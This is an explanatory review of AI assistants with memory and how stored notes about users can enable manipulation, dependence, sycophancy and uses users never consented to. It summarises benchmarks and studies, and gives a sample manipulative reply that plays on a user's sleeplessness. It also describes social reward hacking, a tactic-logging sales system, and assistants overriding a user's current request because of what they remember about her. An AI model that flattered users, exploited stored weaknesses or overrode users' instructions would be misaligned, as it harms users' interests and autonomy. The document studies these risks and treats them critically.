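# AI Assistants That Remember Their Users: Risks of Manipulation, Dependence and Uninformed Consent

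## How assistants remember people, and what counts as manipulation, dependence and consent

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a given text. Early versions kept nothing from earlier conversations. Since 2024 their developers have added memory, a feature that stores some of what a user has said and gives it to the model in later conversations. Someone who mentioned in January that she is vegetarian can ask for dinner ideas in March and get recipes without meat.

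A record of a person's habits, fears and past choices would be useful to a salesperson or a swindler. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether an assistant with such a record, or the company that controls it, could move people to decisions against their own interests, make them need the assistant more than it helps them, or use what they disclose in ways they never agreed to. The evidence comes from philosophy, laboratory tests, experiments, product data and law, and different authors use the same words for different things.

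### From a conversation to a stored note

Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, published by the law firm ZwillGen, that telling an assistant something almost never changes the underlying model, whose billions of internal numbers were set during training. Instead, the application around the model keeps notes and supplies them to the model again each time. Even within one conversation, the application typically resends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new one. The text the model receives at any moment is called its context, and the model has no other information about a particular user.

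To produce the notes, the application first stores the conversation. A model then reads it and writes short statements about the user, following instructions in plain English. *AnchorMem* (2026), a research system, instructs the model to list each speaker's experiences, thoughts, plans and emotional responses "even if they seem minor", to replace pronouns with full names, and to put completeness ahead of brevity. A complaint about a bad night can thus become a line such as "Anna has trouble sleeping", which leaves out the evening and the mood in which Anna typed it.

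New statements then have to be reconciled with old ones. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory service that compares each candidate fact with those already stored. Each fact is kept with links to its source messages, the time when it holds, the time when the system learned it, and a label showing whether it is the user's belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. Without that label, the assistant's guess could later be treated as a fact about the user. Each night the service rewrites the user's profile from the facts that are still current. Mistakes can survive such updates. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A system that updates too readily infers that the user no longer has the allergy, and the error affects later recommendations.

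When the user returns, the application selects which stored statements to show the model. The simplest method is to show all of them. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents this as *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], where *M* is the full list of statements about the user, *q* is the new question, and ‖ means joining the two texts. The model generates its answer from *p*, so every stored statement can affect every answer, even if it is unrelated to the question.

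An assistant with a larger store of memories has to search it. Many systems use embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A question about dinner can then bring up a note about gluten even if they share no words. *Reglos* combines three searches by content with searches by time, place and recency, and drops any fact that turned up only because it was recent. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for stored context when that is likely to improve the answer, not for every reply.

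In the last step, the selected text enters the context together with the new question, and the model writes its reply. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from June 2026, shows the effect by comparing ChatGPT's answers with and without memory when asked what the user would need to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general shopping list and left the user to check which parts were compatible. With memory, it named the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommended one particular trigger. This saved the user work, but it also reduced a list of options to a single purchase, which helps the user as long as the recommendation is based on their equipment and not on a sales target.

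### Four kinds of record

Products combine several kinds of record, which differ mainly in who writes the text and when. *Saved facts* are separate short entries. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, worked this way, and Claude now keeps short topic files that it adds to during a chat. Users can ask for an entry but seldom do. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 96% of 2,050 real ChatGPT memories were saved without an explicit request.

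A *running summary* is a continuous text that a background process rewrites from many conversations. ChatGPT has had one since April 2025, and the newer version can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense once the trip is over. Claude's older system, which some business customers still have, updates its summary every 24 hours. Because a summary blends many conversations, users may find it hard to trace a sentence to anything they said.

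*Search over old chats* retrieves past conversations when a question calls for them, without relying on a prepared summary of the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that subscribers can ask Claude to find an earlier discussion, and that the search then appears in the chat. Finally, a *user-filled profile* holds what the user typed into a settings page. ChatGPT's version is called custom instructions, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a similar box for Gemini. The user at least knows what this record contained when she wrote it.

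All of these are part of the **relationship history**, which is everything an assistant retains about a user from earlier interactions, including facts, inferences, past requests and how the user responded. **Memory** is the product feature that stores part of this history and feeds it back to the model. Turning memory off in ChatGPT, for example, does not delete past chats, and the memory summary that users can read may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. **Personalisation** means changing a model's output according to information about the individual user, whatever its source. An experimenter who gives a chatbot a participant's answers to a personality questionnaire is personalising it without using a memory feature. Many experiments on "personalised" AI work this way, so they provide only indirect evidence about an assistant that has talked with someone for a year.

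### Persuasion and manipulation

**Persuasion** is any attempt, fair or unfair, to use communication to change what someone believes or does. **Manipulation** is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, for example through deception, pressure or a known weakness. **Steering** means moving a user towards a particular choice, whether manipulatively or not. Steering can be acceptable, as when an assistant openly argues for the cheaper of two phones.

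Researchers disagree about where fair persuasion ends. Most work on digital manipulation starts from, or argues with, the account in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019). They use "persuasion" in a narrower sense, to mean offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate. Coercion, in their scheme, removes every acceptable option but one. People usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them, but manipulation is hidden. They define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities, where "covertly" means that she is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. A manipulator can do this by deceiving her, or by telling the truth and playing on a mood, a desire or a known quirk of human judgement.

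Two cases in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's longer article *Online Manipulation* (2019) show how important hiddenness is to their account of manipulation. In one, friends put fine martinis in front of someone who loves them but should not drink. In the other, friends who know she worries about her weight quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides to stay sober. On this account, only the second group manipulated her, even though they led her to the better decision. She could recognize the temptation of the martinis and weigh it, but she could not do the same with a plan she did not know about. The article adds that manipulation does not strictly require targeting, but that an influence can be expected to work better the more closely it fits a person's weaknesses. This part of the theory is the most obviously relevant to memory, since stored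 notes about a person make it easy to target them.

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that the account picks out the wrong feature, because some manipulation is open. One of his cases, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, an employee tries to win a promotion by openly trying to get a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse. Susser and colleagues answer such cases by saying that a target who could not resist was coerced, while one who could resist but did not was moved by bad reasons but still made her own decision.

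That answer saves the definition, but most people would call both the father and the ambitious employee manipulative. Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator uses whatever works and does not care whether it shows the other person any reason to act. Klenk's later post *Rethinking Manipulation* renames this the "indifference view", because "careless" suggested someone lazy, and many manipulators plan with great care.

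The disagreement matters for assistants because, if manipulation has to be hidden, a notice listing the memories behind an answer could remove much of it. On Klenk's view, the notice would not help if the answer still played on something the user was sensitive about. The two sides also differ over intention. Susser and colleagues require that someone intend to hide the influence, but a model trained to keep people talking might learn to flatter them without any engineer planning it. Such a system is easier to describe as indifferent than as intending to hide its influence. Like Klenk's, the working definition above does not require secrecy, but secrecy is still an important aggravating factor, particularly when users have forgotten what they disclosed. Neither definition is a measure of how much harm manipulation does. In a reply to Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock (2019) point out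 that only empirical testing can show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), draws two distinctions that are useful in testing for manipulation. The first is between kinds of harm. Manipulation does *process harm* whenever someone tries to get around another person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. It does *outcome harm* only if the attempt succeeds and the result is bad for the target. The second, similar distinction is between measures. **Propensity** is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, with or without instructions to do so. **Efficacy** is how far its attempts at influence change beliefs or behaviour. A high efficacy score does not prove manipulation, because good arguments also change minds.

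**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user in ways that make its answers less accurate or balanced. It resembles manipulation but need not steer the user toward a particular choice. A sycophantic assistant may just confirm what the user already believes, and it can confirm more of those beliefs if it has stored notes about them.

### Reliance, attachment, dependence and consent

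**Reliance** is acting on an assistant's advice. **Dependence** is a need for an assistant that continues or grows regardless of how much benefit or enjoyment it gives. The two are easy to confuse, and hours of use are not enough to distinguish them. Someone who follows sound tax advice relies on the assistant and benefits from it. Someone who keeps opening the app every evening, though the conversations are no longer helpful or pleasant, may well be dependent.

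**Attachment** is an emotional bond with an assistant, which researchers measure, for example, by a user's distress at losing access. Distress alone does not show dependence, because a person can miss a companion that only helped her. People can also be dependent without being attached. For example, an office worker may be unable to write an email without an assistant but feel nothing for it.

**Consent** is informed, voluntary and revocable agreement to a specific use of one's data or to a specific kind of influence. Disclosing information does not amount to consent, though the two are often confused. If Anna mentions her bad nights to get advice about sleep, she has not agreed to let the assistant use her tiredness to sell her things. Leaving a memory setting switched on also falls short of consent in this sense, however the law treats it. Nor does agreeing to storage mean agreeing to influence.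 Anna might be glad for the assistant to remember her money worries so it can help her budget, but appalled if an advertiser used the same information.

### Three answers from the same memories

Suppose an assistant has stored three statements about Anna: she sleeps badly, she worries about money, and she trusts friendly reassurance. The assistant probably inferred the third from her reactions to earlier replies, since few people would type it. Claude might not store the statement about sleep, because it does not save health topics by default, so Anna has either switched that option on or uses a product with looser rules.

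Anna has $6,000 in an account that pays 4% a year and lets her withdraw at any time. She asks about a two-year savings product that pays 4.5% and charges half a year's interest for early withdrawal. Ignoring compounding, the new product would earn her an extra $60 over the two years. Withdrawing early would cost her $135.

In a *helpful* answer, the assistant gives her those figures and asks whether she might need the money before the two years are up. It asks because of the note about her money worries, and it does not mention her sleep. If she has no other savings, it suggests leaving part of the sum where it is. The assistant can be warm, because warmth suits her, but it reassures her only about things that are true, such as how little she loses by thinking it over for a week.

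In a *persuasive* answer, the assistant openly takes a side. It recommends the new account to Anna because the rate cannot fall for two years, so she will know exactly what she will earn. It also tells her that the penalty is $135 and that this may help her leave the money alone. The assistant has used what it remembers about Anna to help choose which true reasons to put first, and she can check all of them.

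A *manipulative* answer might be: "You've been lying awake over money for long enough. You know I'm on your side. Let's open it now, and tonight you can finally rest." This says nothing false about the account, but it leaves out the penalty, uses her exhaustion to hurry her, and offers reassurance instead of a reason.

If Anna does not realise that her own record shaped those sentences, and somebody intended that, they count as manipulation under both philosophical accounts. If the app lists the memories it used, and she sees the pressure and gives in anyway, Susser and colleagues would have to say that she chose for bad reasons, while Klenk could still call it manipulation. If the new bank account turns out to suit her, there was process harm but no outcome harm. The persuasive answer may also be suspect if the bank pays the assistant's owner for every new account and the answer does not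 mention it, because Anna is then weighing true reasons that someone selected for an undisclosed purpose.

All three answers draw on the same file, so an audit of what an assistant has stored can show what someone could exploit, but not whether anyone does. To learn that, researchers have to examine what models write and what people do afterwards.

### How to read the experiments

Comparing people who use memory with people who do not would be a poor test of its effects, because the two groups may have differed from the start. People who confide in an assistant every day may be lonelier than others, or more interested in technology. *Random assignment* avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets which version of the assistant. In a large enough sample, the groups will then be alike on average in everything except the version they received, so a clear difference in results is probably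 due to the version.

The *control group* in an experiment does not receive the thing being tested, and what it receives instead determines what the difference between the groups means. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, while the others chatted with a model that argued for one side. The comparison therefore measures the chat's effect relative to slanted cards, not relative to receiving neither. To isolate the effect of memory, an experiment needs a control group that uses the same assistant with its memory empty.

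If 40% of the control group open Anna's savings account, and 46% of those whose assistant has memory do, the difference is 6 *percentage points*, or a relative increase of 15%, since 6 is 15% of 40. Headline writers usually prefer the relative figure because it is larger.

Many studies measure opinions on different scales, so researchers often compare effects in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If trust in an assistant is scored from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a rise of 4 points is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group would then score higher than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. That is a small shift for any one person, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

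A *null result* means that a study found no clear effect, which does not prove that there is none. With 200 people in each group, the 6-point difference above would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so the data would fit a slight fall as well as a rise of more than 15 points. With 2,000 in each group, the margin would shrink to about 3 points, and the same difference would count as a clear effect. A twenty-minute experiment can also miss something that takes months to build up, and a questionnaire about opinions can miss a change in what people buy. A null result is most informative when the margin of error is narrow enough to exclude any effect worth worrying about, and even then it holds only for the people, task and length of time studied.

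## The argument that a shared history gives an assistant more influence

Most warnings about assistants with memory rest on the same reasoning, though few authors set out every step. It has five premises:

1. The relationship history contains information about what moves this particular person.
2. It shows which approaches have worked on her before.
3. Repeated contact builds trust and attachment, which make her readier to follow advice.
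4. Someone has a motive to use all this, such as an advertiser or the company that runs the assistant. A training process that rewards approval could have the same effect without anyone planning it.
5. She cannot see when it happens.

The premises about information, past successes and trust describe a power to influence someone, but they do not show that anyone uses it. The argument therefore also needs a motive for using it and a reason why the person fails to protect herself. Some of the premises could be weak without undermining the others. For example, if Anna trusts her assistant enough, a sales pitch that uses no information about her may still work.

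The security technologist Bruce Schneier defends nearly all of this argument in *AI and Trust*. He expects assistants to notice their users' moods, to take on whatever personality each user responds to, and to act as "double agents" for the companies that own them. Some engineers who build memory systems share part of the worry. *ZifaMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI companions, warns that better memory can intensify dependency and manipulation, and *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) mentions "targeted behavioral manipulation" as a possible misuse of long-term profiles. Both warnings appear in discussions of societal impact, not among the findings.

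### What a record shows about a person

An assistant with a note that Anna trusts friendly reassurance has less to guess about how to persuade her than a seller who has never met her. The seller must guess whether to talk about interest rates or peace of mind.

*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's past writing contains this kind of information. The study used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. A model read an opinion and a comment and predicted whether the comment had earned a delta. In some runs it also received a short profile of the person who had posted the opinion. To produce the profile, one model wrote a question about her, such as whether she puts individual autonomy ahead of collective benefit in healthcare. A search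 then found her old messages relevant to the question, and another model summarised them.

With the profile, the F1 score of the model Llama 3.3 70B rose from 33% to 47%. F1 is higher when a model identifies more of the successful comments and raises fewer false alarms. The gain was smaller on a second measure in the same experiment. Shown one successful and one unsuccessful comment at random, the model would rank the successful one higher about 65% of the time without a profile and 68% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. Even with the user's history, it would still misrank about a third of such pairs.

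Park and colleagues also tried four simpler ways of using the old messages, and in nine of twelve comparisons these had lower F1 scores than using no history at all. A long record of someone's messages therefore doesn't guarantee insight into what will persuade them. The memory features in consumer products also select notes to answer questions, not to predict what will persuade. And predicting which existing comment will persuade someone is a different task from writing a new persuasive comment.

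A sceptic could accept all this but argue that tailoring may add little to a good general argument. If a savings account pays more and has no drawbacks, nearly everyone has the same reason to open it. *Persuasion for Good* (2019), a study of human persuaders, points out that a persuasive system could ignore its audience's characteristics if a strategy worked equally well on everybody. But the study found some evidence that the effects of strategies varied with people's personality, moral values and way of making decisions.

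Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, replies that experiments on tailoring have given models only limited information, such as demographic details or personality traits, and that the details people volunteer to an assistant would probably increase its influence. This is plausible, but it is an extrapolation, and the failures of the simpler profiles are a reason to be cautious about it. A better reply is that the sceptic's point applies best to products that suit almost everyone, whose sellers hardly need a profile. Someone selling Anna an account that does not suit her has no good general argument for it, so knowing her particular weaknesses is more useful to him.

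### A record of what has worked

Facts about Anna are one thing, and a log of how she reacted to earlier attempts at persuasion is another. Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, built a system that keeps such a log for selling motor insurance. Each sales approach, such as logic or emotion, has a weight *w*. After every turn, a model estimates how ready the customer is to buy, and the system updates the weight of the approach it has just used:

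*w* ← *w* + *α*Δ

Here Δ increases with how ready the customer has seemed over the last few turns, and *α* sets how quickly the weights change. The system also keeps estimating the customer's trust and sensitivity to price, and it records the discounts she asked for and what she finally accepted. It builds a library of lessons from old conversations. At each point in a conversation, the sales model writes three possible replies, and GPT-5 scores them for persuasiveness and explains why the best one works. When the customer returns, the system adds the eight most relevant explanations to the sales model's prompt. None of this changes the underlying model, so a developer could add it to an ordinary assistant in the same way as any other memory.

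It is much less clear whether this would work on real people. The 60 customers were fictional, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote most of their lines and graded the sales replies. With a small sales model, the average grade rose from 3.2 out of 5 without memory to 4.1 with the full system. With a much stronger model, it rose from 3.5 to 4.7, but a simpler system that only kept rewriting a summary of past conversations also scored about 4.7. The log of sales tactics may therefore have been unnecessary. If that result held for real customers, the plain running summary that many consumer products already keep would be enough to produce the same effect.

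Another objection is that the same log can serve the user. If Anna has kept to a sleep routine only when someone gently explained the reasons for it, an assistant that remembers this can help her keep the routine she wants. Nobody in the debate denies this, but a record of what works on a person can be used for any purpose. An assistant could learn from the sleep routine that Anna responds to gentle encouragement, and a later version could use that to sell her a mattress.

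A shared history can also work against a user when no one is trying to sell her anything. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes assistants that used their settled picture of a user as a reason to resist her current request. When an assistant substituted its own version of a text, people still completed the task, but the texts they sent were less faithful to their instruction. Fewer people finished if the assistant objected openly, though the texts they did send followed the instruction. An assistant that remembers Anna as cautious might similarly soften the angry letter she has finally decided to write.

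### Trust that grows with contact

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that memory builds trust. Drawing on the psychology of human relationships, it names three features that make people feel they are in one: *interdependence* (what each side does affects the other), *irreplaceability* (the relationship would lose its character with a different partner) and *continuity* (past exchanges shape later ones). A chatbot that remembers its users has continuity by design and becomes harder to replace as it accumulates knowledge that no rival has, while one that starts afresh each time offers little of the three. People are also more inclined to take advice from those they feel close to, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that studies of political persuasion based on a single exchange understate how persuasive an assistant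 could be in a lasting relationship.

But people have bonded with machines that remembered almost nothing about them. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately with ELIZA, his very simple imitation of a psychotherapist. Replika, a companion app designed for bonding, had no long-term memory when *Artificial Influence* (2023) described it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that recommendation systems store a great deal of information about people, few of whom feel close to them. Memory is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for attachment. It may still strengthen a bond with a system that already talks like a companion, but experiments are needed to test this.

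Contact can also reduce trust. After six months Anna may have learned that her assistant is good with recipes and unreliable on tax. It is sensible for her to trust it more on subjects where it has been right. The argument holds only if the trust it earned on recipes carries over to its advice about savings accounts.

### Socioaffective alignment

Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system do what people want or ought to want. Developers do this by specifying goals and then using feedback to check whether the system meets them. Kirk and colleagues argue that a lasting relationship interferes with both steps, because the system can change what the user wants and how she judges the results.

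Suppose Anna first asks an assistant for help with sleep, then comes to prefer a nightly chat with it to phoning a friend. She rates the chats highly. By the usual standard the assistant is doing well, since it satisfies her current wishes and gets good feedback, but it has helped to produce both. *Socioaffective alignment* is the proposal to take this mutual influence into account when judging a system. Kirk and colleagues call the corresponding failure *social reward hacking*, in which a system uses social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions to earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. This can happen even if neither the system nor its makers have bad intentions.

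The proposal raises three questions that each user would have to answer for herself. Should the assistant give her what she wants now, or challenge her for the sake of what she will want later? How can she tell her own choices from those the assistant has led her to? How much companionship should she take from it if that leaves less for other people? In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) illustrate the first question with a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. A product that serves only the immediate wish will hand over the cigarette. They add that relationships with AI companions have no natural end, so a bad pattern can continue indefinitely. They present their account as hypotheses to test.

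The weak point of socioaffective alignment is measurement. Friends, books and teachers all change what people want, often for the better, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes of preference remain hard to distinguish from undue influence. Their framework identifies what developers should worry about but does not yet give them a way to test an assistant for it.

### Who would want to use it

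The simplest motive is advertising. *Artificial Influence* imagined a user who asks a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner and gets the name of a restaurant that pays for mentions. A chatbot can word its recommendation for that one user, whereas a celebrity's commercial is the same for millions of viewers. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which announced that Claude would carry no advertising, gives an example close to Anna's case. When a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertisers would explore causes such as stress and habits, while one with advertisers has an additional reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, though that does not make the argument wrong.

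OpenAI holds the opposite view, that a company can sell advertisements without letting them influence the advice. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that advertisements would never influence answers, that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it would put users' trust before revenue. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, information ChatGPT has about a user can still affect which advertisement appears beside the answer if advertising personalisation is on.

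Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the plan, doubts that the promises will last. In an essay that the newspaper DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she writes that the first advertisements will probably follow the rules but that the company is creating strong incentives to override them later. She recalls that Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. Facebook abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that changes the company had marketed as giving people more control had exposed private information. Facebook's history does not prove that OpenAI will do the same, but it does show that a sincere promise at launch is weak evidence of what a company will do five years later.

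Miranda Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, extends the comparison to companies that carry no advertising. Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and previously worked on AI policy at Meta. She argues that language models are fairly interchangeable, so customers may leave as soon as a rival releases a better one, but an assistant that already knows them is harder to leave. Unlike an advertiser, a company funded by subscriptions has little reason to push Anna into a bad savings account, but it does have a reason to make her need its assistant. Bogen's argument therefore supports the worry about dependence better than the worry about steering. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, make a harsher charge against companion apps, whose product is intimacy.

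The comparison with social media fits only in part. People usually come to an assistant with a task and may notice if it goes undone, whereas they often open a social feed with no particular aim. But a feed mostly ranks what other people have posted, while an assistant writes the words itself and can fit them to one reader. Bogen thinks memory could have more far-reaching effects than social media had, especially in assistants that also act on a user's behalf.

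Training can lead an assistant to flatter users even if it has no motive to do so. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts how OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after four days because it flattered users. The company blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Feedback also rewards useful answers, so it does not inevitably produce flattery.

### What the user can see

Anna sees only one answer and cannot compare it with the one her neighbour got, or with the one she would have got if her file had been empty. A list of search results at least shows the alternatives side by side. Hitzig adds that people confided in ChatGPT partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes her as calling the result "an archive of human candor that has no precedent".

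Companies answer that customers would find out and leave. When Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial about chatbots that interrupt intimate conversations to sell things, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded, "We are not stupid, and we know our users would reject that" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam Altman's skin*). The quick withdrawal of the flattering update supports Altman, since it shows that a company can respond fast to a visible fault. But that fault reached a great many people at once, and they could compare their experiences. Users would have no such common pattern to notice if an assistant steered each of them differently.

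Noticing does not always lead to distrust either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an experiment with personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. When asked about the drawbacks of such advertising, 26 participants named manipulation and 22 said the advertisements had lowered their trust. Most participants (120) still tended to trust the chatbot because it seemed accurate and helpful. People who dislike such advertising in general may still trust the product they are using, although a short experiment cannot show whether they would keep paying for it.

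### Friends, doctors and other confidants

Anna's doctor, sister and oldest friend may together know everything the assistant has stored about her, and most people would consider her lucky. Why should it be dangerous for an assistant to have the same knowledge?

Schneier answers that human confidants have other reasons to behave well. Doctors, lawyers and accountants need intimate information to do their work, so the law gives them *fiduciary duties* to act in their clients' interests. Friends have no such legal duties, but they have morals, a reputation to protect and secrets of their own that Anna knows. Schneier argues that a company will behave only as well as the law and its reputation force it to. He thinks people will mistake a service for a friend because it talks like one. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) uses its title as a term for the situation in which users trust an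 agent that seems supportive while it pursues goals at odds with theirs.

Another safeguard, according to Ireri, is that knowledge about a person is usually spread among several people. A doctor might know about someone's insomnia and a sister about their debts, but hardly anyone knows a person across a whole lifetime, which limits how much influence any one of them can have. An assistant that drafts Anna's emails, explains her blood tests and plans her budget has all of this information in one place, and its operator can use one new instruction to change how it treats millions of people.

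Friends have interests of their own, and some of them gossip. A human confidant with a motive to exploit what he knows can do terrible harm. Kirk and colleagues cite police figures of £94.7 million lost to romance fraud in a year. The comparison with human confidants therefore leaves intact the claim that closeness and knowledge give influence, and shifts the dispute to motives and duties. If Schneier is right about what keeps doctors honest, a legal duty of loyalty on the companies that run assistants could remove much of the danger, even if the assistants kept all their notes about users.

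### What the argument predicts

If this argument is right, an assistant that remembers a user should change more of her beliefs or choices than the same model with an empty memory discussing the same topic. The gap should be wider when the assistant's notes contain things she has confided than when they contain only her age and a personality score, and wider still when they also include a log of her past reactions. Giving the assistant a stranger's notes should remove the advantage. If the wrong notes work as well as the right ones, people are responding to the appearance of personal attention, and the information adds nothing.

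Effects should also grow with time, and two possible reasons are that the assistant has more information about the user and that the user trusts it more. To separate these, researchers could give Anna's complete file to an assistant she has never used, and empty the file of one she has used for months. If information accounts for most of the effect, the new assistant should persuade her about as well as a familiar one with its file intact. If trust does, the familiar assistant should keep most of its influence even with an empty file.

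Where a company earns money from particular choices, we should expect its assistant's recommendations to drift towards those choices, especially in products funded by advertising rather than subscriptions. We should also expect models trained on users' approval to become more agreeable as they accumulate notes about those users. If memory mainly serves the user, however, people should still endorse their decisions after learning how the assistant chose its words. If memory leads to dependence, we should expect some people to use the assistant more even as it helps them less.

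Finally, telling people which memories shaped an answer, and who profits from it, should weaken the answer's effect. If it does not, the influence never depended on secrecy. The argument is hard to refute because small effects fit it as well as large ones.

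## Tests of models that hold stored memories

To test whether memory makes an assistant more agreeable, researchers put the same question to a model twice, once with notes about a user in its context and once without, and compare the answers. These tests are cheap enough to cover many models and thousands of questions. Because no users take part, the tests show how memory changes a model's answers but not whether it changes what people believe or do.

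### Mistaken beliefs in the notes

Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space without giving her own view, but the assistant has stored her earlier remark that she was taught at school that it is. The assistant should ignore the remark, because it is not evidence about the wall. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. On its factual questions, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 74% correct answers without memory and between 56% and 63% with memory, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. The share of answers that followed the user's mistaken belief rose from 19% without memory to between 32% and 43% with it.

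Better search would not solve the problem. Some of the benchmark's other questions are about preferences the user has since changed. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, one memory system found both the old and the new preference for 99% of these questions, but the model answered only 24% of them correctly. Across three memory systems, about 60% of all errors came after the system had found the relevant memory.

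Pulipaka and colleagues built PersistBench by searching for examples that make models fail. One model wrote short lists of memories, each paired with a question, and another scored how badly three test models failed on them. A search program then kept varying the examples that caused the worst failures, and people checked the results for realism. In 200 of the final examples, a stored belief could distort an answer that should be objective. In another 200, memories from one part of the user's life could leak into an unrelated answer. The remaining 100 require the model to use a memory, so that a model cannot do well by ignoring its memories.

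The median failure rate among 18 models was 98% on the examples about beliefs and 53% on those about leakage. GPT-5.2 did best, but still failed 59% of the belief examples. The search favoured examples that made models fail, so it is hard to accept Pulipaka and colleagues' view that their sycophancy results approximate the risk in real products. The scoring was also strict, because each model answered three times and one bad answer counted as a failure. Under this rule, a model that goes wrong in 40% of single attempts will fail 78% of the examples if the attempts are independent.

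In the same study's control tests, removing the memories greatly reduced sycophancy, and swapping in another user's memories made leakage 2 to 12 times less common. The models were therefore responding to the content of the memories, not just to their presence.

Memory can also make answers worse without making them sycophantic. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who often talks about cooking and then asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two protocols for loading web pages. A good answer would not mention cooking. Overall scores on the benchmark's 1,700 items were 26% to 61% lower with memory than without it. More than half of those items test whether answers become repetitive, so the overall drop is not mainly about sycophancy. But on questions containing a factual mistake, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the user also fell with memory,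 from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44.

Hu and colleagues also measured the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. Even after adjusting for differences in length, they found that the retrieved memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question.

### Notes compared with the full conversation

An earlier conversation might influence a model even without a memory feature. To separate this effect from that of stored memory, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built the MIST benchmark from 598 existing questions about science, medicine and moral choices. For each question, a model invented a misconception that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two models then acted out a conversation in which a user expressed that misconception to an assistant. The tested model answered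 the original question with no history, with the whole conversation, or with only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from the conversation.

The main score counts only questions that the model answers correctly when it has no history:

sycophancy = *P*(*y* = *b* | *y*₀ = *c*)

Here *y*₀ is the model's answer without any history, *c* is the correct answer, *y* is the model's answer when given the conversation or the notes, and *b* is the wrong answer that the user's misconception supports. The score is the share of originally correct answers that switch to the user's mistake.

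On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 6% of cases when it could see the whole conversation. With notes, it switched in 18%, 34% or 41% of cases, depending on the memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from under 2% with the conversation to 40% with notes from Mem0, the worst system. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from about 1% to between 3% and 4%. Memory seems to do the most damage on questions that have no firm factual answer.

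Bensal and colleagues blame the step that extracts the notes. On the moral questions, Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes per conversation, which usually recorded the user's belief but not the assistant's objection. When the researchers made the simulated assistant more critical, the rate hardly changed with Mem0 (from 44% to 42%) but fell from 25% to 16% with Zep, a system whose notes seem to retain more of what the assistant said. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 7%.

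Another of their experiments suggests that lost detail is only part of the explanation. When the model saw the whole conversation, the rate on moral questions was about 6% if the text was presented as ordinary conversation and 21% if it was presented as a set of memories. When the model saw only the extracted notes, the rates were 20% and 31%. Calling the text a memory therefore appears to raise the rate about as much as shortening it does. The model may treat a "memory" as something it is supposed to act on.

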